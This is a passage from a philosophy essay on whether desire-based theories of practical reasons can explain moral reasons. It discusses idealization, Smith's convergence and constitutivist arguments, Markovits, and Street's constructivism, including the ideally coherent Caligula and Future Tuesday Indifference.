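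It is less clear why coherence is an improvement. Hubin imagines someone who wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Her desires would be tidier if she wanted all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but she doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

The fully informed person these theories appeal to may not be possible. Connie Rosati (1995), in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good", doubted that one self could take in all the lives a person might lead. To compare them fairly, a person would have to know what each is like for the one living it, but having lived one life changes how she would experience another. Sobel had similarly argued that someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what the next would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. This problem is more serious for someone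 choosing a career than for Ronnie, who needs to know only what the party and an evening at home would be like.

### Examples and advisers

Once we have settled what a person's ideal self is like, her reasons might depend on what that self would do in her place, which treats the ideal self as an example to follow. Or they might depend on what the ideal self would want her to do as she actually is, which treats it as an adviser.

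Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, gives an example that favours the adviser. A man wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Eating an apple now would give him more pleasure in the long run than eating a chocolate, so his ideal self, who is never tempted, would eat the apple. But the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he could resist it only by causing himself pain. If that pain would be bad enough, his ideal self would want him to eat the chocolate. That seems to be the right advice, though it isn't what the ideal self would do.

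An adviser can allow for ignorance as well as weakness, so the man with the petrol still has a reason to check his glass. This version of the theory avoids the mistake that Robert Johnson discusses in "Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy" (1999).

A drawback of the adviser version is that it allows people to have reasons that could not motivate them. An ideal self can want Nate to go home, even though his surprise party can't motivate him to go. Those who accept desire-based theories because they think reasons must be able to motivate may therefore be reluctant to adopt this version.

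### Why correct desires at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) asks why anyone who thinks that desires create reasons should want to correct those desires. It makes sense to change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is a better guide to it. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and there would be no point in improving it. Similarly, correcting our desires makes sense if it helps us detect reasons that exist independently of them, but subjectivists deny that there are such reasons.

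Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, their theory implies that the man has a reason to drink the petrol. If they rely on corrected desires, they get better results but have no explanation of why corrected desires should matter. He thinks the right results aren't enough, because someone could design any number of theories to produce them. He allows that subjectivists can escape the dilemma by proposing to revise our ordinary idea of value rather than describe it.

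Sobel replies with an example about finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These precautions ensure that she responds to what each flavour is really like. They don't assume that one flavour is the right answer, and the tester needn't have any idea which she will choose.

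On this account, idealization reveals independent facts, but they are facts about the options, not about reasons. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she imagines it and, in a sense, doesn't want the marriage she would actually have. A subjectivist who thinks people have reasons to get things because they want them can therefore say that corrected desires matter because they are more truly desires for their objects.

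Enoch also suggests that actual desires are the natural starting point for subjectivists, who want a person's good to engage her and not be alien to her. Sobel answers that people aren't alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for them to refuse the advice because it might give them desires they don't yet have.

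Hubin instead proposes using information only to find the means to a person's actual basic desires. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign she had no basic desire for it. Enoch objects that this view also has to explain why it favours some desires over others, and he renews his challenge to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer seems right, but it justifies only the improvements that show a person what her options are like, such as more information and imagination. Making her desires more unified doesn't do this, so a theory that requires unity needs some other justification for it. This matters because the arguments for universal reasons rely on what rationality or agency requires, not just on information. A man who knows exactly what next year's agony will be like may still be indifferent to it now, as Parfit supposed,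 and Liz may know exactly what a child feels without this changing what she wants.

### Would fully rational people agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that there are reasons for action only if all fully rational people would want the same things, and that we can have some confidence that they would. By "all" he meant every possible agent. Agreement among actual people would not be enough, he explains in his 2024 paper, because if they all wanted only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and morality would be different in a world where people wanted something else.

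The claim allows rational people to like different drinks, because Smith counts a person's tastes among her circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, the good wine at the local bar would be a reason to go there. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thinks this deals well with matters of taste, but points out that people don't treat all their preferences this way. Allan Gibbard, for example, dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Gibbard calls the second kind of preference an ideal.

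If Smith is right, rational people must agree about which preferences are ideals and share all their ideals, including those that have nothing to do with morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about it, but don't think that people who dress badly are irrational. Smith has to say that such personal ideals would disappear if people were fully rational.

The theory could account for Larry's reason to look after Anne, because rational people might all want to take care of their own children if they had any. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, examines an apparent tension between Smith's acceptance of reasons that depend on a parent's own point of view and his claim that ideal desires don't vary from one agent to another.

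Smith gave two arguments that reasons require such agreement. One is that people who argue about reasons must be talking about the same thing. If reasons depended on each person's desires, "a reason" would mean a reason for me when I say it and a reason for you when you say it. Sobel replies that two people can disagree about whether Ronnie has a reason to go to the party, because there is a fact about what Ronnie would want after deliberating properly.

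Smith also argues that if people's rational desires differed, they would depend on the desires those people happened to start with, which are arbitrary and so can't justify anything. Sobel answers that this is just what Humeans deny, since they think an arbitrary preference for chocolate gives a person a reason to choose it. He adds that Smith's view absurdly implies that if rational people turned out not to agree, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain, or to choose ice cream she likes over ice cream that disgusts her.

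#### Evidence for agreement

Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to bring people to agree, even in disputes that once seemed impossible to resolve. He thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths that reflection alone can establish. *Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a blog post, compares Smith's account of value with a parallel account of truths we can know without experience, which says they are what we would all believe if our beliefs about them were as informed, coherent and unified as possible. The post suggests that we have as much reason to expect coherent desires to converge as coherent beliefs about such truths.

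Sobel doubts that history supports Smith. People have often reached agreement because of factual mistakes, force, religious authority or a shared upbringing, or because those who might have objected couldn't. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures agreed because of good arguments. Even then the evidence would concern only human beings. Smith's claim covers every possible agent, so, as Sobel remarks, we couldn't make ourselves right by killing everyone who disagreed.

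Hubin argues that correct deliberation has no tendency to produce agreement between people whose basic desires are sufficiently different. Suppose one person wants others to flourish for its own sake and another wants them to suffer and die for its own sake. Even with no false beliefs and unlimited time to deliberate, each may end up with a perfectly unified set of desires that the other finds appalling. Deliberation could even increase disagreement. Two people who disagree slightly about income tax might become a radical egalitarian and a supporter of laissez-faire as they correct their mistakes and work out their principles.

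Hubin also thinks it almost certain that some people could unify their desires in two equally good ways. If so, there may be no fact about what such a person would want if she were fully rational. This is a problem for anyone who makes coherence part of the ideal, including subjectivists who don't expect people to agree. They could reply that a person has a definite reason only where all her possible ideal selves want the same thing. That would preserve many ordinary reasons but leave others unsettled.

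#### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith now agrees that his argument fails. He had supposed that argument would improve people's moral beliefs and that their desires would change to match, until everyone believed and wanted the same things. In his 2024 paper he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with contractualist ones.

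If they can't both be ideal reasoners, one of them must have started from bad premises. But we can't identify the bad premises as those that lead away from the truth about what is desirable, because on Smith's theory that truth depends on what ideal reasoners want. In 1994 he said that people who go wrong are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say what these failings are without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would have.

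The theory Smith defended in 1994 was already desire-based in name only. It explains Liz's reason to help Katie by what a fully rational Liz would want, but it implies that she would want the same thing whatever desires she started with. Her own desires therefore contribute nothing to the explanation, and Smith called his account anti-Humean.

### What every agent must want

If reasoning doesn't lead people to the same desires, perhaps being an agent does. Constitutivism is the view that reasons or moral norms apply to agents because of the features something must have to be an agent, or to be an ideal one. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, thinks the view could provide an argument moral philosophers have long sought, which would show that each of us would choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances.

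Velleman proposes that agents necessarily want self-understanding. On his view, a person who acts, rather than merely moves, is trying to do what makes sense to her given her idea of herself, and considerations that would help her make sense of an action are reasons for it. This is a desire-based theory because every agent actually has this aim. But spending an evening tormenting a child may make sense to Liz, given what she knows about herself, so self-understanding does badly on the condition of universality as a source of moral reasons. Even if it always favoured morality, everyone's reasons would depend on one particular desire, as Schroeder objected.

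#### Smith's ideal agent

Smith's later argument concerns what an ideal agent would want. Its main steps are:

1. Some kinds of thing set a standard for their members. A parasite lives at the expense of its host, for example, so a good parasite is one that does this successfully. Judith Jarvis Thomson calls such kinds "goodness-fixing".
2. Agents are things that can learn about the world and satisfy their desires in it, so they too can be better or worse of their kind. An ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do, and it is no accident that she does.
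3. We should prefer the theory of reasons whose ideal agents do this most reliably, provided that it isn't less economical than its rivals.
4. If ideal agents need only be informed, coherent and self-controlled, their success is fragile. What an agent wants now may lead her to frustrate what she will want later, and other people may get in her way.
5. Their success would be more secure if they all wanted every agent to have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy desires, and all wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities.
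6. These desires to help and not to interfere are therefore part of being an ideal agent, and everyone has the reasons they support, whatever she happens to want.

The first two steps use a nonmoral kind of goodness, so Smith avoids relying on the moral premises that divided Singer and Scanlon. He also drops the claim that all reasons require agreement. Moral reasons come from desires that every ideal agent must have, while other reasons come from desires that an ideal agent could lack. Ronnie's reason to go dancing can therefore depend on his tastes. Smith excludes small children and kangaroos, which act on desires but can't understand that they could be open to criticism for ignoring a reason.

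The step about helping others is the hardest to accept. Liz might be more secure if other people wanted to help her, but it doesn't follow that she would be more secure if she wanted to help them. A tyrant could protect herself by dominating everyone else. Smith replies that her success would still be fragile, because she might lose her power. That is true, but an agent whose success depends on other people being ideal might also find herself among people who aren't. Smith says that less than ideal agents who have self-control will still tend not to interfere, because they will believe they have most reason not to. This assumes they accept his theory of reasons, or at least its conclusions.

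#### Bukoski's objections

Bukoski's *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016) raises several objections to earlier versions of this argument. Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* sets them out and tries to answer them, though she isn't convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

Bukoski argues that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. An ideal agent can be an excellent specimen of her kind, or she can be the fully rational counterpart whose desires, according to Smith, determine what we have reason to do. Even if the excellent specimen must want to help, our reasons depend on the rational counterpart, who may not. Lindeman replies that a counterpart without the desire to help might sabotage her own ability to form true beliefs about what is desirable, so that any true beliefs she formed would be true only by luck. We exclude ignorant counterparts for the same reason,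 so we should exclude this one too.

He also asks why an ideal agent has to preserve her capacities, since a good missile destroys itself when it hits its target. Lindeman answers that even a missile's guidance system must last until it has done its job, and that an agent's job is never done. People don't finish caring for their families or being good neighbours the way they finish telling a joke. This describes most people well, but an agent who wanted only to dance to the song now playing would have nothing left to do when it ended, and it is hard to see why still being able to act would make her a better agent.

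Finally, Bukoski objects that Smith treats other people as if they were an agent's future self, which seems to assume the impartiality Smith wants to derive. According to Lindeman, Smith relies instead on two similarities between an agent's relation to herself over time and her relation to other people. She can affect both her own future capacities and other people's, and she depends on both her past self and other people. If she hinders someone whose help she later needs, she will have hindered herself. Since she might come to depend on anyone, an ideal agent must want not to hinder anyone.

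This answers the charge of assuming impartiality, but it makes the explanation of moral reasons worse. On this account, Katie's need matters to an ideal agent because Katie might one day be useful to her. A desire to protect her own prospects would also be enough, if the agent fully knew whom she would need. Lindeman says that ideal agents must be prepared for every possibility, however unlikely, but a desire to help whoever turns out to matter would prepare them just as well.

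#### Why be an agent?

Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) raises a more general objection to constitutivism. If someone is told that agents necessarily have a certain aim, she can reply that she would be content to be a "shmagent", who is just like an agent but lacks that aim. The rules of chess don't give anyone a reason to play chess instead of a similar game with different rules. Likewise, the aims of agents seem to give us reasons only if we already have a reason to be agents.

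Many constitutivists reply that we can't choose whether to be agents, because even asking for a reason is something only agents do. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have overestimated Enoch's objection because they have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority.

Smith can answer Enoch more directly than Velleman can. He says that Liz has a reason to help because her ideal counterpart would want her to, and he supports this with an independent theory of reasons. He doesn't claim that she must already want to help, or that she would stop being an agent if she didn't. Enoch accepts in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails* that Smith's view, if Smith is right about it, is better placed than earlier versions. But being a bad parasite is nothing to regret unless one has a reason to be a parasite, and Liz may say the same about being a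 less than ideal agent. Smith's theory of reasons has to explain why she is wrong. Sobel's defence of idealization won't help, because someone who wants to torture a child and knows exactly what torture is like has a desire that is truly for its object.

Smith calls this theory anti-Humean too, and he is right about its moral part, which explains Katie's claim on Liz by a desire that Liz lacks and would not gain by becoming better informed or more coherent. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism in general collapses into Aristotelianism, which judges things by the standards of their kind, and Smith's comparison with parasites makes it easy to see why.

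Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, rejects Velleman's and Smith's theories and offers an alternative that remains Humean. He bases reasons on the desires of ideal agents and argues that everyone has reasons to cooperate with other cooperative agents, so that they can all satisfy their desires. This result is less ambitious than Smith's. It would give Liz a reason to deal fairly with her colleagues, but it isn't obvious that it would protect a small child who has no part in any cooperative arrangement.

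### From valuing oneself to valuing others

Markovits tries to derive moral reasons from consistency alone in *Moral Reason* (2014). Like Williams, she thinks that a person's reasons depend on her own ends and on what it would be rational for her to want given those ends. Her argument develops one of Kant's. Applied to Brett, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Brett values finishing his PhD and thinks it worth pursuing.
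2. It is worth pursuing because it matters to him, so he must think that what matters to him is important.
3. He is therefore committed to thinking that he himself is important.
4. Other people have ends that matter to them, and nothing relevant distinguishes him from them.
5. To be consistent, he must value other people too.

Like the overdetermination hypothesis, the argument works whatever Brett wants, but it doesn't require that helping Katie make a PhD more likely. It also explains the reason to help Katie better than Smith's argument does, since it implies that Brett should help her because she matters. It is still a desire-based theory in a recognizable sense, because it starts from the person's own ends and adds only a demand for consistency.

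A Humean can resist the argument at the second step. Ronnie can go dancing because he likes it, without any view about whether he or his likings are important. According to the Humean, Ronnie's liking for dancing explains his reason to go whether or not he believes that it does. If valuing an end required a judgment about one's own importance, many ordinary desires wouldn't count as valuing anything, and the argument wouldn't apply to people who had only such desires.

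The move from oneself to others is also open to question. Brett could say that his PhD matters to him and Katie's recovery matters to her. This is consistent because it treats them alike, but it gives him no reason to help her. Christine Korsgaard, whose argument for moral obligation also draws on Kant, argues that reasons are essentially public, so that one person's reasons can be reasons for everyone. Ben-Moshe (2023) reports a similar objection to her argument, that it shows only that reasons aren't essentially private. Ben-Moshe defends a qualified version of her conclusion by drawing on Adam Smith's account of the moral sentiments, which suggests that the move to others requires some appeal to feeling as well as consistency.

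Markovits could reply that Brett thinks his PhD is worth having, not merely that it matters to him, and that it would be arbitrary to think this only of his own projects. This reply is persuasive for the many people who see their ends that way. It doesn't apply to Liz if she regards an amusing evening simply as something she wants. Sobel's earlier objection to Markovits, that immoral action needn't be incoherent, seems correct in her case.

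### How the arguments compare

The table scores the arguments of Smith and Markovits against the five conditions on an explanation of moral reasons.

| Condition | All rational agents agree (Smith, 1994) | Ideal agents want to help and not interfere (Smith, 2024) | Valuing one's own ends requires valuing others (Markovits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Met only if rational agents agree | Met if the argument succeeds | Met for people who value their ends, if the argument succeeds |
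| Universality | Met if every possible rational agent agrees, which nobody has shown | Met for every agent who can understand reasons, if the argument succeeds | Met only if every agent sees her ends as worth pursuing |
| Independence from particular desires | Met: present desires make no difference | Met: no actual desire is needed | Met: any valued end will do |
| Weight | Met if rational agents also agree on how much things matter | Vague | Depends on whether people must value others as much as themselves |
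| Right explanation | Good, if what they all respond to is Katie's need | Doubtful: helping makes ideal agency more secure | Good: other people matter |

Smith argues that everyone has reasons to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do what she wants, but he acknowledges that his argument does little to show how to balance these reasons. He suggests that people could agree on social rules to make the reasons more definite, or that philosophers could look for the best way of balancing them, starting from these reasons instead of their moral convictions.

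Smith's premises leave a gap in the answer to the too-few-reasons objection. He defines an action as wrong if there is a decisive moral reason not to do it. So whether it is wrong for Liz to torture a child for amusement depends on whether her reason not to interfere outweighs her reason to do what she wants. It surely does, but the premises require only that the ideal agent's desire not to interfere be "suitably strong". If social rules had to settle how strong that is, Liz's reason would be only as strong as the rules made it.

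## Humean constructivism and the ideally coherent Caligula

Smith and Markovits tried to show that anyone who acts or values things at all is committed to caring about other people. Sharon Street thinks nobody can show this. On her view, Humean constructivism, a person's reasons follow from that person's value judgments taken together, and people whose judgments differ enough have different reasons. She set out the view in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) and "What Is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?" (2010). Street accepts that her view implies a perfectly consistent torturer would have reason to torture.

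### Withstanding scrutiny

Suppose Ronnie judges that the dancing is a reason for him to go to the party. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo quotes Street's condition that Ronnie is right only if his judgment withstands "scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons", where A is the person whose reason it is. According to Street, passing this test is what it is for Ronnie to have the reason, not just evidence that he has it.

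In Street's terms, a person's practical standpoint is the point of view made up of her value judgments. Any creature has one if it takes some things to be better than others, or takes some things to call for other things.

Other constructivists exempt some values from the test. *Two Essays on Constructivism* (Sankaran 2014) explains that Rawls derives principles of justice from an imagined choice and builds into the choosers' standpoint the idea that citizens are free and equal, without asking whether that idea would itself pass. Street exempts nothing, although we can test any one judgment only by relying on others.

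A critic may suspect Street of choosing the test's standards to suit herself. She replies that they are part of what it is to value anything. Suppose a woman claims to have conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, knows that she can get there only by plane, and claims to have no reason at all to take one. Street thinks that if the woman has all this clearly in mind, she isn't really making the judgments she claims to make, rather than making them and breaking a rule. Similarly, nobody can judge, with full awareness, that the same fact both is and isn't a reason for the same action.

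People often lack full awareness, and this leaves room for mistakes. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, reconstructs how Street gets from the Rome case to a claim about reasons:

1. Someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and who knows that she must take a plane, will judge that she has a reason to take one if she thinks about it clearly.
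2. If she must take a plane but doesn't know it, she still has a reason to take one by her own lights.
3. So the judgment that she has this reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments.
4. So she has a reason to take a plane, even if she sincerely denies it.

A person's judgments can also conflict without her noticing. In the handout's version of another of Street's cases, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. The chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says that the deeper judgment prevails, and that depth depends on how strongly Beth holds a judgment and how close it lies to the centre of her web of judgments. Her judgment about a long life supports many of her other plans and draws support from them, so she has conclusive reason not to eat the chili. For Street,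 depth makes some of a person's reasons weightier than others and varies from person to person, roughly as strength of desire does for a Proportionalist.

### Valuing and desiring

Street distinguishes value judgments from desires because only value judgments commit a person to others of the same kind. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a blog, explains this with her case of a man who must have his leg amputated in order to live. He can want to live and also want not to lose his leg. But if he judges that he has conclusive reason to live, and knows that only the operation will save him, he can't clear-headedly judge that he has no reason to have it. The blog adds that the contrast relies on a narrow sense of "desire" as little more than a whim. In Williams's broad sense, which covers dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, value judgments could count as desires.

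Starting from value judgments helps with some odd cases. Quinn's radio man sees nothing in favour of turning on radios, so his disposition gives him no reason to turn them on. This approach doesn't help with Margaret and Lucille, at least if Margaret judges that her Martian scene is worth building and Lucille judges that murder is worth committing.

This makes it harder for Street to explain what a reason is. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, she equates valuing something with judging that one has reason to promote it. If so, she can't define a reason in terms of valuing without circularity, which is one side of Schroeder's dilemma for Humeans who restrict the desires that count. Michael Ridge has read Street as reducing reasons to facts about psychology, as Schroeder does, but Sankaran argues that this reading is mistaken. If Sankaran is right, Street explains which reasons people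 have without reducing the idea of a reason. On her view, what a person has reason to do still depends entirely on attitudes that person might have lacked, which troubles critics of the Humean theory.

Sankaran also discusses an objection by Dale Dorsey. Suppose Sankaran judges that he ought to pet his dog, Hastings. On Street's account, the judgment is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgments. Dorsey asks what makes it true that the judgment withstands scrutiny. If the answer is that this further claim also withstands scrutiny, the same question arises about that claim, and so on without end. If logic and the meanings of words settle it independently of him, then not every standard comes from his own standpoint. And if he decides for himself what his judgments commit him to, he can't be wrong about it. Sankaran answers that the deliberative practices of a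 person's community determine the content of his judgments. That would let a community correct someone who claims an end but refuses the means, though it wouldn't determine which ends he should have.

### Is there anything that every valuer must value?

Street shares much of this framework with Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian constructivists think that moral obligations come from our nature as rational agents and so bind all rational beings. The blog Philosophy Etc (2009) reduces the dispute to whether there is something you have to value if you value anything at all. Korsgaard answers that you have to value humanity, while Street answers that there is nothing, or almost nothing. The blog notes that Street thinks anyone who values anything must value taking the means to her ends.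 It adds constructivism itself, in so far as it has implications about what to do. Neither will help Katie, since Liz takes the means to her ends very efficiently.

Korsgaard's argument begins with the roles through which people understand themselves, such as teacher, daughter or citizen. Each role gives a person reasons. But a teacher can ask why being a teacher should matter to her, and then ask the same about her answer. Korsgaard thinks the questions end only when she reaches her identity as a human being, a creature that needs some such roles to act at all. If she didn't value that identity, she would have no ground for valuing her other roles.

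In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Street replies that the questions don't lead there. A person can doubt any of her values by relying on the others, but she can't step back from all of them at once and still ask whether to keep them, because she would have no standard left for answering. It would be like asking whether a house is bigger without comparing it with anything. So the questions stop wherever the person's own values do, which may be with humanity, her family or the glory of her country.

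This reply is convincing against the demand for a final justification. But it leaves open whether valuing involves some other commitment, and Street can't rule out every future Kantian argument. She holds that the existing arguments fail and sees no reason to expect a better one.

### The consistent torturer

The Roman emperor Caligula was notorious for his cruelty. Allan Gibbard (1999), reviewing Korsgaard's lectures, imagined an improved version of him to show that consistency doesn't guarantee morality. Street calls him the ideally coherent Caligula. The improvement consists of stipulations:

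- He judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, and he values nothing more deeply that torturing them would frustrate.
- He makes no mistake about the facts. He knows exactly what his victims feel and what his amusements will cost him.
- None of his judgments contradicts another, and he recognizes that he has reason to take the means to his ends.

By stipulation, Caligula has already reflected as well as anyone could, so we cannot suppose that better reflection would reveal some sympathy in him. The case also does not assume that he is mad, self-deceived or weak-willed.

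His judgment that he has reason to torture people therefore withstands scrutiny, and on Street's account it is true. If he values torture most deeply, his reason is also conclusive, and he ought to torture people. Schroeder could at least deny that Lucille ought to stake out her victims.

According to *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, a familiar complaint is that constructivism gives people both too many reasons and too few. It gives Caligula a reason to torture people, which he shouldn't have. And someone who could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything may have no reason to do so if none of her judgments imply that she has one. Caligula's case raises both problems, because his victims' pain gives him a reason to torture them and no reason not to, when it ought to count against torturing them. Critics such as Parfit therefore reject the theory, as they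 do over Liz.

*Applications in Metaethics* diagnoses the error more precisely, though it doesn't discuss Caligula. In the Rome case, the first three steps may well be true just because of what valuing is. The fourth moves from what a person has reason to do by her own lights to what she has reason to do. The handout argues that this step depends on a substantive view about reasons, using an example in which one person judges another's reasons. If I judge that you have conclusive reason to get to Rome, and you can get there only by plane, then by my lights you have a reason to take a plane. But it would be absurd to infer from my judgment that you actually have that reason.

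The handout argues that Street has to rely on intuitions about reasons to reach the fourth step, though it doesn't deny the step itself. Street claims to appeal only to intuitions about what counts as valuing. She argues that a person's deepest judgments decide what reasons she has because the question is about this person's reasons, and a person is in an important sense to be identified with what she values most deeply. The handout replies that this still assumes that a person's identity determines her reasons. I can agree that torturing people makes sense by Caligula's lights but deny that this settles what reasons he has.

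If this is right, Street's critics are free to reject the premise that links Caligula's consistency to his having reason to torture, and many reject it because of Caligula. She then needs some way to weaken the intuition against her.

### Imagining such people fully

Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) tries to do this. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Real people who resemble Caligula aren't ideally coherent. The emperor himself presumably also wanted loyalty, safety and admiration, and probably loved somebody. Cruelty would have conflicted with some of these, so on Street's view he may well have had strong reasons to give it up.
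2. Our reactions to cruelty come from dealing with real people. When we hear about the ideally coherent Caligula, we picture someone like the emperor and respond as we would to him.
3. To picture the right character, we have to remove everything in him that torture would frustrate and keep it out for his whole life. He never feels shame or regret, and no friendship or loyalty ever gives him pause.
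4. What remains is so unlike a human being that he is closer to an intelligent alien. It is much less shocking to hear that such a creature makes no mistake about its reasons.
5. Our own reasons stay the same. We value his victims' lives, so we have every reason to stop him.

The first step is right about many cruel people. It also shows that Street's view is more demanding than it looks, because it implies that a torturer can be wrong about his reasons. How far this goes depends on how the view resolves conflicts between judgments, and *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a difficulty here. Suppose you have decided that you ought to have lunch, and the café offers soup or salad. You confusedly judge that you ought to order the soup and that you ought to order the salad, though you know you can have only one. According to Street, neither is then a genuine judgment,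 so neither gives you a reason. Asking which judgment you hold more deeply doesn't help, since you hold both equally weakly. Street's view therefore seems to imply that you have no reason to choose either, though there is something to be said for each.

The obvious reply is that you judge you ought to have lunch, and that this gives you some reason to take any sufficient means to it. The paper answers that killing yourself is a sufficient means to ending your hunger. Many people firmly judge that they have no reason at all to do that, and a constructivist should respect such a deeply held judgment. Suppose that a cruel man is divided in the same way between judging that he ought to spare a prisoner and judging that he ought not to. If neither judgment is deeper and none of his other judgments bear on the matter, the conflict gives him no reason to spare the prisoner.

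A second difficulty is that evil people may be coherent without being alien. A slave-owner could love his family, keep his word to his neighbours, value courage, and hold a consistent set of judgments on which the people he owns don't count. Correcting his factual errors about them might weaken his view, but it might not if the view doesn't rest on factual claims. He is recognizably human, so Street's fourth step doesn't apply to him. She would have to argue that nobody like him is coherent, which is a large empirical claim, or accept that he too makes no mistake about his reasons.

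Even the extreme case may not support Street's view, because Caligula's strangeness can make us less confident of any verdict about his reasons, including hers. We don't think a shark has reasons to be kind, but a shark doesn't judge anything to be a reason. Caligula does, and he understands what pain is like for the person who feels it.

### Future Tuesdays

The title of Street's 2009 paper refers to a man Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday, knowing that he will feel the agony and how much it will hurt. Parfit thought this irrational, because the day on which a pain falls is no reason to care less about it. Like cases of future agony in general, this case challenges Street's view without raising any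 question about morality.

Street asks what happens to the man with Future Tuesday Indifference when Tuesday comes. One possibility, as Philosophy Etc's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, is that his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets having arranged an agonizing operation. Street points out that his earlier and later selves would then be at war. On Monday he would have to plot against his Tuesday self, for instance by making sure that he couldn't cancel the operation. He now seems less like one person with a silly preference than like two parties with opposed interests, and we can understand the Monday man's actions as we understand an enemy's.

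Alternatively, he may not mind the pain on Tuesday either. Then it is doubtful that he is in agony at all, since agony is bad because the person dislikes what he feels, as Sobel and Parfit agree. Street's verdict that he has no reason to avoid the sensation is then acceptable.

Philosophy Etc rejects both readings and argues for a third. The first reading also has a problem. The Monday man knows that the Tuesday man will hate his pain, so Sobel's transfer principle would give the Monday man a reason to cancel the operation. Street could adopt something like that principle and count a person's later judgments as part of his present standpoint, but this would be a further assumption about which of his judgments settle his reasons, and nothing in the man's outlook on Monday requires it. If she doesn't adopt it, the warring selves explain why his choice is intelligible, but they don't remove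 the thought that someone about to suffer terribly has a reason to prevent it.

Parfit can also reply that it doesn't matter how unfamiliar these people are. Street's theory is about what makes any fact a reason for anyone, so a merely possible person can be a counterexample. Street agrees that the theory applies to all possible people, but she argues that our intuitions about distant possibilities are weak evidence and tend to get their force from more familiar cases. That seems fair about alien minds but less persuasive about pain, since the Tuesday man's pain is the familiar kind.

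### Shared reasons without necessity

If valuing as such doesn't commit anyone to particular values, Humean constructivists need to explain why people agree as much as they do. Street attributes this agreement to humans' common history. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she argued that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, since creatures that cared for their children and cooperated with their group left more descendants. Maclure, who defends a version of Humean constructivism, thinks such an account must also explain how morality continued to develop through people's shared history.

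Almost everyone therefore has reasons to look after children and not to torture them, and many of these reasons lie deep in a person's outlook. People may have such reasons even if they deny it. If Larry thinks that fathers in general have reason to take care of their children, he is committed to having a reason to take care of Anne, even if he has never applied the thought to himself. If he doesn't think so, and nothing else he values implies it, Street's view gives him no reason to take care of her.

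This is the kind of overlap Schroeder wanted to explain, and explaining it this way doesn't require that any desire at all would produce it. The overlap is also contingent, so it fails the universality condition. Street thinks people can accept this. Someone's love for her husband depends on chance, since she would probably have loved another man if she had grown up elsewhere, but noticing this needn't make her love him any less. Similarly, a person who values other people's lives can know that she would have been indifferent to them if her history had been different. Knowing this gives her no reason to stop valuing them, since any such reason would have to come from something else she values.

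The comparison holds for a person who considers only her own commitments. But a wife doesn't think that strangers who fail to love her husband are overlooking a reason, while people who condemn torture usually do think that torturers are overlooking one. Parfit thought the loss was far greater, because he believed that unless some things matter independently of anyone's attitudes, nothing matters. Street replied in "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters" (2017) that things can matter to people, and that this is the only kind of mattering worth worrying about.

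Street's Darwinian argument also supports accepting the result about Caligula. If some truths about value held whatever anyone valued, we would need to explain why natural selection gave us values that match them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this happened by accident, and Street thinks it scientifically implausible that our ancestors survived because they detected such truths. So a critic who rejects constructivism because of Caligula must explain how we know that Caligula is wrong. The argument is controversial, but it makes rejecting constructivism uncomfortable too.

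More recent criticism has challenged the theory's claims to novelty and neutrality. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, raises five objections, among them that the theory needs substantive normative assumptions, that it is a kind of relativism, and that it leaves people too little room to be mistaken. The first agrees with *Applications in Metaethics*. The charge of relativism is hard to resist, although the relevant standpoint is an individual's and not a culture's. On this theory, Caligula could be wrong about whether his dungeon is secure, and a less coherent man could be wrong about whether he has reason to torture. The coherent Caligula can't be wrong about whether he has reason to torture, but critics think he is.

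### Criticizing someone who makes no mistake

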